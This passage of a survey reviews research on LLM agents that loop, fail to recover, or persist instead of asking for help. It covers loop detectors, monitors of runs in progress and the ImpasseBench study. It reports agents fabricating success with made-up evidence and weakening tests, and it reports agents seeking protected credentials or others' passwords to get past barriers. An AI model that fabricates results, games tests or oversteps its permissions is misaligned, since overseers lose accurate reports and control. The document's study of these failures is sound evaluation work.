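Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compare results as well as calls. Let aₜ be the call at step t and oₜ its result. Step t is a repeat if

(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step i

In one run, an agent was counting groups of online servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Checking results as well as calls matters because when a Qwen3-8B agent repeated a call, it received something new 29.9% of the time. A rule that looked only at calls would have flagged those repeats too.

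Runs with at least one such repeat failed 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.4% for other runs, averaged over six models. Hard tasks probably explain part of this gap, since they make both repeats and failures more likely.

On the trace, this rule correctly ignores step 6 but wrongly flags step 4, where the export was still running. It misses the currency changes because each result contains a different time. A developer could remove the times before comparing, but would need to know in advance which parts of a result don't matter. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses a higher threshold. According to Chen and colleagues, it classifies an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. This never happens in the trace.

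### Alternation and longer cycles

A detector can find alternation by looking for four calls in the pattern A, B, A, B. In the trace, this rule correctly fires only at step 10. In other runs, it would wrongly flag an agent that alternates between waiting a minute and checking a job.

The rule finds only cycles of two calls. Zenkri and Brock counted any sequence of three or more actions that recurred, which covers longer cycles but misses the two-call cycle here. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found three agents that kept returning to the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps, while switching between the graphical interface, macros and scripts.

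*CURA* tried a rule that flagged a run when a sequence of three actions recurred at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most 8 of the last 20 actions were new. The rule agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It raised false alarms when an agent had to format table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that moved from one wrong approach to another without repeating a sequence. *CURA* concludes that a detector needs a sign of progress, such as a change in a file.

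### Returning to the same state

*TIDE* (2026) looks for cycles in the state of the environment. A cycle starts in one state and returns to it without passing through any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is a cycle by itself. A cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately repeats the previous cycle, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is then

loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles ÷ all actions

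An agent can therefore try something and undo it once without a penalty.

In this trace, the state consists of the export's status, the contents of totals.csv and the report's currency. Steps 7 and 8 change the currency from euros to dollars and back, and steps 9 and 10 repeat that cycle, adding two actions to the count. Step 4 adds another because it repeats the previous status check and again nothing changes, so the loop ratio is 3/10. If the state also included the number of rows exported so far, step 4 would no longer count and the ratio would be 2/10.

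These figures follow the paper's definition, but its pseudocode, taken literally, would not count the currency loop. The pseudocode compares each cycle only with the last one that ended, and when two actions alternate, those two cycles always overlap (here the last one to end is steps 8 and 9, from dollars back to dollars). If the released program works the same way, the published ratios leave out every loop longer than one action.

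The published ratios vary widely. In FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the player crosses a grid and avoids holes, 63.3% of Mistral-7B's actions were in loops, compared with 0.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and none of DeepSeek-R1's. Between two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 15.8% to 1.0% in a block-stacking task but rose from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake. The FrozenLake increase contradicts *TIDE*'s conclusion that larger models in the same family consistently loop less.

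A low ratio also does not mean that an agent is doing well. Llama-3.1-8B spent 5.4% of its FrozenLake actions in loops but solved 12% of the puzzles, while the larger Qwen3 model spent 37.7% in loops and solved 61%.

### Similar reasoning

An agent may keep the same plan while its calls change, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also measured the word overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the reasoning before one call and before the next. It classed reasoning as stagnant when the similarity exceeded 75%. This happened in 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's.

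The measure doesn't show whether the agent is responsible for the lack of progress. In the published example, an agent wrote on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its calls. It was trying to call the tool for giving up, so the fault may have been in the software around it.

On the trace, the rule flags step 5, where the agent repeats its reasoning about the export word for word. It also flags steps 8 to 10, because the sentences about the currency share 8 of 10 distinct words, or 80%. If the agent had written "still looks wrong" at step 8, the similarity to step 7 would have been 8/11, or 73%, and the rule would have missed that step.

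### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how varied or uncertain a set of choices is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 bits if one option is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely.

*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, measures how certain an agent is of its next action from the probabilities that the model gives each token. It compares the agent's recent steps with runs that never looped, using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be lower than those in the other. Agents that later looped had become unusually certain of their actions tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. Unlike the other rules, this method gives an overseer time to intervene. But it requires the model's probabilities, which a trajectory usually doesn't contain,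 so it can't be applied to the ten-step trace.

*TIDE* also found lower entropy at loop steps than at other steps and attributes the loops to overconfidence. But entropy can also be low because the next action is obvious, such as checking a job that is still running, so low entropy is a reason to inspect a run rather than proof that it is stuck.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) looks for the opposite sign. It calculates the entropy of the tools an agent used in a recent window of calls, and treats a sudden rise to a high level as the start of a "meltdown", in which the agent switches between tools without a plan. The two approaches are compatible because an agent can use many tools and still be certain of each choice.

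In the trace, the entropy of tool use over a window of four calls peaks at 1.5 bits at steps 7 and 8, just after the agent has found the March figure and moved on. It is zero at step 10, because the last four calls all used the currency tool. A rule based on rising entropy would therefore flag the wrong part of the run. A rule based on zero entropy would flag the loop, but it would also have flagged a fourth status check in a row. If the window counted arguments as well as tools, the entropy at step 10 would be 1 bit, since the agent chose dollars twice and euros twice.

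More varied tool calls don't necessarily help, either. In the joint exercise, when the testers raised the randomness of Model E's choices from the lowest setting to the highest, it made about 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%.

### What the rules find

| Rule | Reworded search (step 2) | Poll (steps 3–5) | Useful repeat (step 6) | Alternation (steps 7–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
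| Same call as any earlier one | Missed | False alarm | False alarm | Found |
| Same call three times in a row | Missed | False alarm | Ignored | Missed |
| Same call and same result | Missed | False alarm | Ignored | Missed |
| Pattern A, B, A, B | Missed | Ignored | Ignored | Found |
| Repeated cycle of states | Missed | False alarm | Ignored | Found |
| Reasoning more than 75% similar | Missed | False alarm | Ignored | Found |
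| One tool in the last four calls | Missed | Ignored | Ignored | Found |

No rule reliably detects when an agent repeats a failed search in different words. A detector could flag different calls that return the same result, but it would also flag an agent that is ruling out several possible causes and gets "no match" each time. Someone has to judge whether the new wording had any chance of working.

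The state is generally better evidence than the text when the detector has access to it. Identical commands can take an agent through different rooms, and results with different times can describe the same setting. In the trace, comparing states reveals the currency loop, but comparing results does not.

Often only part of the state is visible. For agents that work through a screen, *TIDE* treats two nearly identical screenshots as the same state, even though a file that isn't shown may have changed. It also requires the actions to match exactly, so an agent that clicks an unresponsive button at slightly different points can escape detection.

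A step can also help the agent without changing the state. The search at step 6 changed neither the file nor the report, but it found the figure the user wanted. *TIDE* allows for this by counting only immediate repeats of the same cycle. A rule that treated every step without a change as wasted would penalise a coding agent for reading the code before editing it.

Repeating a call can be useful even when the state and the result are the same as before, if the agent has lost the earlier result. Harnesses often replace old parts of a long transcript with a summary. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories that a harness had shortened in this way and either kept or deleted the record of the latest completed call. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and in 48.8% when it was missing. Reading a file again is sensible when its contents are no longer in the transcript,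 but it would look like a loop to someone reading the complete log.

Missing records don't explain all the repetition, though. The same model looped in 57.3% of runs with summaries, but also in 29.0% of runs with the full history.

Some agents repeat themselves and still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated from the third time an agent took the same action in the same state. This happened in 159 of 334 tasks across three benchmarks, and the agent completed 24 of those 159. The paper therefore uses repetition as a signal that the agent may need help, not as proof of failure. For agents that operate a computer, *CANDID* (2026) first uses a simple rule to pick out possible loops, then has a model judge from the task, the screen and the recent steps whether the agent is making progress. The same model runs the agent, so it may make the same mistakes about the task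 when it checks for loops.

### Loops written into the program

An endless loop can also be in the program around the model. For example, a developer might write a harness that prompts the model for a plan until the reply has the right format, with no limit on attempts. Unlike a loop in an agent's behaviour, this one is visible in the code before anyone runs the agent.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a tool for finding such loops. It traces which parts of a program can lead back to themselves, including through agent frameworks. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly call models or tools, or make the stored history grow, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on one agent's turns isn't enough if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model deciding to finish doesn't count as a firm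 limit either.

The researchers scanned 6,549 public repositories of Python agent software. Code analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues checked the extra alerts from two other AI-based methods, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, and there may be more that no method flagged. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops over three runs on the same candidates.

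Reviewers confirmed a case if they found no effective limit on repetition in the code, even if they had not watched the program run forever. When the model returned an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA asked it for "a real output" and called it again, with no limit on retries. If the model usually gives a proper answer on the second attempt, users may never notice the problem.

IAL-Scan can't detect an agent that makes no progress inside a program with adequate limits. Even under a firm limit of 50 steps, the agent in the trace could change the currency another 40 times. The record of a run can also miss loops in the program. One confirmed case was a planner that discarded the error and asked the model for a new plan each time it couldn't read the reply. A log of only tool calls would show none of those attempts.

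## How recovered runs differ from failed ones

Errors and loops are common in successful runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later overcame. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, agents looped or left the right path in 51% of successful runs. An overseer who sees an error therefore needs to know what features the runs that recover have in common, and whether those features appear early enough to be useful.

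Zhao and colleagues compared 610 successful runs with 1,184 failed ones on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each ran in three harnesses, and the 21 combinations solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Most of the models date from 2025, so the strongest agents of late 2026 probably fail less often and may fail differently. The study left out runs that crashed or timed out, which may have removed some of the longest futile runs.

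### Three points in a failed run

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the whole run and decided on the final labels, which marked three steps.

| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, determined the failure (not always the first one) | 7 |
| Loss of recoverability, or "lock-in" | The point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery | 12 |
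| First visible sign | The first output that revealed the error | 16 |

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had started building in the wrong folder, and the annotators marked that step as the point of lock-in. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

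The agent could presumably still have moved its files at step 23. The lock-in label marks only the point after which an agent did not recover, and every failed run has such a point. It may come well before recovery became impossible. Finding where recovery became impossible requires restarting the run from each step, as Shen and colleagues did. They also found that careful readers often blame steps that did not reduce the agent's chance of success. The close agreement between annotators here shows only that they applied the labels consistently.

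The median gap between a run's decisive error and its lock-in was one step. Most runs therefore had a shorter window for repair than the five steps between the median decisive error and the median lock-in would suggest. The two points fell on the same step in 39% of failed runs and were more than ten steps apart in 20%.

### Responding to signs of trouble

Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible (by the annotators' labels) in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs. The 92% must refer to successful runs that had a sign, since only 74% did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a sign appears than on whether the agent acts on it.

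That is plausible, but the comparison favours the successful runs. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents had the whole run to respond, while agents in failed runs typically had 12 steps. In many failed runs, the first sign of the decisive error came after lock-in. If the 37% counts those runs as not responding, it partly measures how late the signs arrived. The annotators also read complete runs, so they could see how each one ended.

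An agent can notice an error and change its actions but still fail because it misread the cause. This happened to one agent that had to create a shared folder. Its command failed with the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that the computer didn't have sudo, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually set up the folder in a different place. Unverified assumptions of this kind accounted for 30.7% of decisive errors, more than any other type. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, and neglect of a stated requirement for 14.9%.

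Teams of agents show a similar pattern. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of such teams. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the mistake. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

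A run in which the response fully worked would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample, which makes the zero less striking. A model also did all the labelling, and the researchers had no comparable human annotations to check it against. Still, the pattern fits the sudo case. When an agent replans, an overseer should check whether its explanation of the failure has changed along with its next action.

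### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the rest by what the agent mainly did with its remaining steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
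| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem used more steps than repeating the same approach. It is also harder to detect. The agent keeps making new changes that each make sense on their own, so a program that looks for repeated calls may find nothing.

Zhao and colleagues count all these steps as wasted, which seems too harsh a judgment of the checks. Even when a check comes too late to save the task, the agent can still use it to recognize the failure and report it honestly.

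Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, including some in which another behaviour took up most of the steps. In 84% of cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues infer that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause of it. The timing doesn't settle this, because an agent that invents a result usually stops looking for the real one. The fabrication could therefore end the recovery itself, and the annotators would then mark lock-in at the same step.

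Successful repairs were also shorter, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend capping repairs that run longer than successful ones typically do. But about half of the successful repairs took at least 5 steps, so a cap at that point would cut many of them off. To set a cap well, a developer would need to know how often a repair that has already lasted, say, eight steps still succeeds, which can't be worked out from the two medians.

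### A monitor that sees only the start

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognise these failures while a run was still going. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 beginnings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. In one version they gave the monitor only the task's name, and in another they added the main requirements.

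The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the cases past lock-in when given the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most with errors that look like normal work. A monitor that doesn't know what the user asked for is unlikely to notice that the agent is building the wrong thing. The share of cases caught rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements and from 15% to 32% for false assumptions. It barely rose for obstacles in the environment, from 38% to 42%, presumably because an agent that keeps hitting a missing program or a dead connection looks stuck to any reader.

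The 82% would not carry over to a service where most runs succeed, because half of the test runs had failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs have passed lock-in when the monitor checks them. If it catches 28.8% of those, it raises about 14 correct alarms. The monitor also gave false alarms on 2% to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs. At a rate of 2.5%, it would wrongly flag about 24 of the other 950 runs, so only about 38% of its alarms would be correct.

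### Whether a failed edit makes the next one worse

Older data seem to show that each failure makes recovery less likely. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran a coding agent on GPT-4 Turbo with a syntax checker that rejected faulty edits and prompted the agent to retry. Attempts to edit a file eventually passed the checker 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit, that fell to 57.2%.

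The definition of recovery could produce this drop by itself. The researchers counted a recovery only if a successful edit came immediately after the failed ones. If an agent first reopened the file to check the indentation, which is often sensible, they counted it as not having recovered.

The chance of eventual success can fall sharply after a failed edit even when later edits are as likely to pass as the first, because the agent may do something other than edit again. If x is the share of edits that pass at the first try, then 0.905 = x + (1 − x) × 0.572, so x is about 0.78. Suppose that every later edit also passes 78% of the time, but that after each failure the agent does something other than edit 37% of the time. Eventual success is then about 90.5% at the start and 57% after one failure.

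Agents made an average of 2.2 failed edits before recovering and 5.6 before ending unsuccessfully. If every edit had the same chance of success, both averages would be about 1.2. Some sequences of edits therefore went much worse than others, either because failures made later edits less likely to succeed or because those edits were harder from the start.

Differences in difficulty alone can make the success rate fall across repeated tries. For example, a set of 10,000 errors might contain 5,000 easy ones, each with a constant 0.8 chance of repair per try, and 5,000 hard ones, each with a constant 0.1 chance.

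| Try | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Repaired on this try | Pooled chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 1,250 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 200 | 4,050 | 565 | 0.13 |

The pooled chance of repair falls from 0.45 to 0.13 because the agent repairs most of the easy errors early and leaves the hard ones, even though no single error becomes harder to repair. The retry formula works the same way, with persistent faults in place of hard errors.

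Experiments that changed only the transcript have shown that failed attempts left in it can harm later ones. Success rates can also fall because the remaining errors are hard, and a falling rate alone isn't enough to tell how much each effect contributes. Clearing the transcript helps if old failures are misleading the agent, but not if the remaining errors are simply hard. The distinction matters less for deciding whether to try again, because two failures make a third more likely under either explanation.

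### Returning to the path

A fair comparison needs runs that went wrong in similar ways. *How GUI Agents Fail* comes closer to this with GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten phone apps. The researchers mapped each app as a network of screens linked by actions, so they could tell when an agent left the routes that lead to its goal. Eleven models attempted every task under two sets of instructions, with at most 15 actions per run.

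The researchers took the first departure from the path in each run and checked whether the agent returned within its next three decisions. They compared runs on the same task, with the same instructions, in which the agent had strayed at about the same stage and after similar progress, which left 1,035 runs. The success rates mentioned earlier, 25.9% when the agent returned within three decisions and 12.8% when it did not, come from these runs. The 95% interval for the difference is 8.0 to 18.3 percentage points.

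The matching did not include the model, so part of the difference could arise because better models both return and succeed more often. A second analysis, of 2,230 runs, also adjusted for the model, and the difference was 10.2 points.

Even so, the researchers don't claim the effect is causal, because they could not control how hard each error was to undo. An agent one tap away from the right screen can easily go back and has lost little, while an agent that has changed a setting it can't find again will struggle to go back and has lost more. Speed made no clear further difference once the analysis accounted for whether the agent had returned.

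With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks, the most of the eleven models, but returned to the path after only 56% of its departures, the lowest rate. GUI-Owl, a small model built for operating screens, completed 17% of the tasks and returned after 82% of its departures. The difficulty of the errors may also explain Sol's low rate, since a strong agent avoids many easy mistakes and the ones it does make may be harder to undo. An evaluator comparing how well two agents recover has to give both the same fault, as benchmarks that break tools on purpose do.

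### Run length as a signal

An overseer can easily count steps, and failed runs tend to be longer. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Yang and colleagues had earlier reported a median of 12 steps for successful runs and a mean of 21 for unsuccessful ones, but a few very long runs can pull up a mean.

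Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. An obvious explanation is that hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often. To test this, they compared different agents on the same task and found the opposite pattern, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

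The comparison within tasks doesn't mean that a long run is a good sign. It compares strong agents with weak ones, and strong agents may take more steps because they read and test more. Each agent attempted each task only once, so we can't tell whether an agent's longer attempts at a given task go better or worse than its shorter ones.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest watching what an agent does in its first ten steps. Across 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (correlation 0.68). But each agent kept nearly the same habits on simple and complex tasks. An alarm for early edits would therefore mostly flag weaker agents, and an overseer who chose the agent probably already knows if it is weak.

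Patterns of actions predict failure better than run length does. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Automata from Agent Traces* using the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. On SWE-agent runs, length alone scored 0.659 and features based on the order of actions scored 0.790.

About a third of the way through a run, their early-warning monitor reached an F1 score of 0.904, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914. The AUROC at about that stage, which doesn't reward flagging everything, was 0.66.

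Even that figure may partly reflect how hard the tasks are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor tested on many tasks at once can do well by recognising the hard ones. Such a predictor may not detect whether a particular attempt has gone wrong, which an overseer needs to know before restarting it.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) holds task difficulty constant by ranking repeated attempts at the same coding task. After 20,000 tokens, neither a model based on simple counts nor a small neural network could tell which attempts would succeed. The count model scored 0.496 on tasks that agents usually solved, which is no better than chance, and results on harder tasks were no better. By the end of the run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the correct patch separated the outcomes weakly, with a score of 0.62,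 but a monitor in real use wouldn't have the correct patch.

Something may still have gone wrong by then. The early losses that Shen and colleagues measured by restarting runs can be real even if such simple predictors don't detect them.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Successful runs stayed closer to the set of tool calls that successful runs share, but no gap was detectable in the first half of the run. After a call outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee reports that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by mid-run raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. That gain is a little surprising, because at that stage successful runs had barely begun to stray less than failed ones.

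## Stopping and asking for help

Restarting a run helps only if a fresh run could succeed, even though the restart rule recommends it whenever a fresh start has better odds. If the agent lacks permission to edit the file it must fix, every new run will be refused in the same way, and the agent should report the problem to someone who can grant permission. The agent can ask for help too late, after dozens of useless calls, or too early, when one more try would have worked. To tell these errors apart, an evaluator has to know when the agent had seen enough to decide.

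### The sufficient-evidence point

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, mark the point in each run when the agent has enough evidence that it needs help. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes bug-fixing tasks that an agent could normally solve and breaks something in its working environment. In one version, the folder with the source code is read-only and belongs to root, the computer's administrator account. The agent's first edit fails with a "permission denied" message. This message isn't enough evidence, because agents can often change file permissions themselves. Once the agent has also seen that root owns the folder, or has tried to change the permissions and failed, it has good reason to think that only someone with more authority can restore access.

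A run's sufficient-evidence point is the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to tell whether it needs outside help. Over-persistence means continuing past that point when only outside help can restore progress. Premature handoff means giving up before that point, or before retrying after a fault that may be temporary.

Each fault has its own standard of evidence, and a program checks the agent's calls and results against it. For a missing software package, the agent must have seen the import fail and tried to install the package without success. When the service that runs the agent's commands stops responding, the standard is three failed calls in a row, because in another version of the tasks the same error clears after two. This threshold is specific to the benchmark. In real use, an agent doesn't know how long an outage will last and has to weigh the odds that another call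 will work, as in the earlier retry calculation.

### Why a fixed step limit fails

A simpler rule would stop every agent after, say, ten steps. Three of the recorded runs show the problem.

| Agent | Fault | Evidence sufficient | Run ended | Effect of a ten-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Read-only source folder | Step 13 | Step 80, budget used up | Stops before the agent has met the fault |
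| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Missing package | Step 3 | Step 80, budget used up | Stops seven steps late |
| Kimi K2.5 | Command service fails at steps 4 and 5, then recovers | Not applicable | Step 24, bug fixed | Stops a run that was about to succeed |

A limit of 25 steps would save the third run, but it would let the second agent continue for 22 steps after it had its answer. No single limit works for all three runs, because agents meet faults at different times and need different amounts of work to understand them.

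The final result doesn't show which of the two mistakes an agent made either, because the bug stays unfixed whether the agent quits at the first error or uses up its budget.

### What agents did after they had the evidence

Chen and colleagues used 102 tasks from ten Python projects, along with twelve faults that they call blockers. Six blockers, such as the read-only folder, persist unless the agent gets outside help. Three prevent testing but still allow editing, so the agent should finish the repair and say that it is untested. Two are temporary. In the last, the reported bug is already gone, and the agent should check this and say so. Eight models attempted the tasks with up to 80 steps each, for a total of 19,371 runs, including some without any fault.

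Almost all the runs come in pairs. In one run, the agent had only its ordinary tools. In the other, it also had `escalate_to_human`, a tool that files a request for help and ends the run, and instructions on when to use it. Even without this tool, an agent could end its run honestly by submitting its work as unverified and saying why.

When barriers persisted, agents without the tool collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs. In pairs where both runs collected sufficient evidence, agents without the tool had it after about 7.5 steps on average, then made 38.9 further calls, and used up the budget in 34.0% of runs. Agents with the tool had the evidence equally early, but made 17.5 further calls and used up the budget in 6.7% of runs. The tool therefore seems to have affected what agents did with the evidence more than how they gathered it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the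 tool from that of its instructions.

The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Bugs fixed when nothing is broken | Calls after evidence, no tool | Change with tool | Stopped by a limit, no tool | Stopped by a limit, with tool | Runs with a help request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
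| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | −42.4 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | −30.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | −4.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | −0.9 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

Skill at fixing bugs does not reliably predict when a model will stop. The smaller Qwen model fixed the fewest bugs and rarely asked for help, but it also rarely over-persisted for long. Without the tool, it submitted its work as unverified in 96.5% of its blocked runs, as the benchmark requires. This was the highest rate of the eight models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 3.3%. Few help requests therefore don't by themselves indicate over-persistence. Qwen's reports were weaker than its timing, though,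 and only 70.9% named the fault and cited evidence from the run.

### Handing off too early

The tool also caused a few premature handoffs. When the command service failed twice and then recovered, agents with the tool asked for help in ten of 816 runs, nine of which were GPT-5.6 Terra's. In all ten, the agent handed over without repairing anything. Across both temporary faults, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although the difference could be due to chance.

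Terra gave up in nine of its 102 runs with this fault. All nine were among the 15 runs where the editing tool failed first, rather than the 87 where the command line did. Terra and Kimi together had 24 runs where the editor failed first. They carried on in 14 of these and produced a repair every time, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In ten of the 14, they switched to the command line and never went back to the editor. An agent that hands off because one tool has failed may therefore be overlooking another that works.

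The tool made almost no difference when the bug was already gone. The right response was to point out the mismatch and change nothing, which agents did in 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. This case has no error message, and the agent has to conclude that the user's request rests on a mistake. The tool's instructions were about broken infrastructure, which may be why they didn't help.

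### Unsafe workarounds

Some agents responded to a barrier by trying to get around it. Chen and colleagues counted requests to obtain or read protected credentials, and attempts to weaken existing tests or run them against substitute code. They counted a request even if the system refused it. In pairs where both runs had sufficient evidence, 3.89% of the runs without the help tool contained such a request after that evidence appeared, compared with 0.68% of the runs with the tool. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash had by far the highest rate, at 18.0% of its blocked runs, while the two Qwen models had none.

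Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the sufficient-evidence point. That fits their explanation that agents turn to unsafe methods when legitimate ones run out. But that point usually came within the first ten steps of a run that could last 80, so most requests of any kind would have come after it.

Shorter runs also leave less time for unsafe requests. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a simple model of this. Suppose an agent can't complete a task within its permissions. On each attempt it has a probability e of getting past its limits and a probability g of stopping safely, and otherwise it tries again. If neither probability changes and nothing else ends the run, then

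chance that the run ends outside the agent's limits = e / (e + g)

If both probabilities are 1%, half of the runs end outside the limits. If an easy way to ask for help raises g to 9%, only a tenth of them do, even though the agent is still just as likely to overstep on any one attempt.

Run length doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement in ImpasseBench. There was roughly one run with an unsafe request for every 1,000 calls after the evidence without the tool, and one for every 2,600 with it. This comparison would exaggerate the change if agents mostly make unsafe requests late in a run, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the run with the read-only folder, where the first came at step 69.

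A new strategy can therefore be worse than a repeat. Resending a refused edit wastes a call but usually does no harm, whereas looking for someone else's password oversteps the agent's permissions even if it works.

Counting repeats is also a poor way to compare the agents. When the command service failed permanently, Kimi K2.5 made an average of 70.6 further calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74.0. Exact repeats made up 79.3% of Kimi's calls but only 5.9% of Haiku's. A repetition detector would flag Kimi but miss Haiku, even though neither could make progress.

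### Reminders and reports

Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the help tool, so Chen and colleagues tried having the harness show it the evidence. A program checked for telling combinations of results, such as a refused edit, a root-owned file and a failed attempt to change its permissions. When it found one, it added a message that listed the results, prompted the agent to consider what work was still possible, and included a partly completed help request, though the agent could still carry on.

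They tested this on 102 other tasks with five persistent barriers. When the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and let the agent continue with its remaining steps. The reminder raised the share of runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. Nearly all the extra requests came from the four barriers where the harness could issue a reminder. With the unwritable source folder, for instance, requests rose from 4 to 79 of 102 runs and repairs from 2 to 43. A real user would have to read the request and fix the problem, which takes longer than a script and may not happen at all.

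The reminder failed one test the researchers had set in advance, which was to show that it did no harm on tasks without a fault. The success rate on those tasks fell from 50.3% to 49.0%. No reminder appeared in any of those runs, so the drop was probably due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a larger loss.

A request for help is useful only if the reader can act on it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra grade 3,149 requests from the main experiment without telling it which model had written them. It rated 74.1% as sufficient and the rest as partly sufficient. Almost all the requests stated the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. The most common flaw was an incomplete description of the agent's own progress, which affected 35.7% of requests, so a colleague taking over might not know what the agent had already changed or tested. Kimi asked for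 help in 82.0% of its blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its requests were sufficient. Terra rated its own requests highest, with 92.1% sufficient, and no human graders checked whether it favoured its own style.

A good report can also come late. In one run with the read-only folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the barrier clearly and asked for write access, but it did so 30 calls after collecting the evidence.

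### Calling a source useless and searching on

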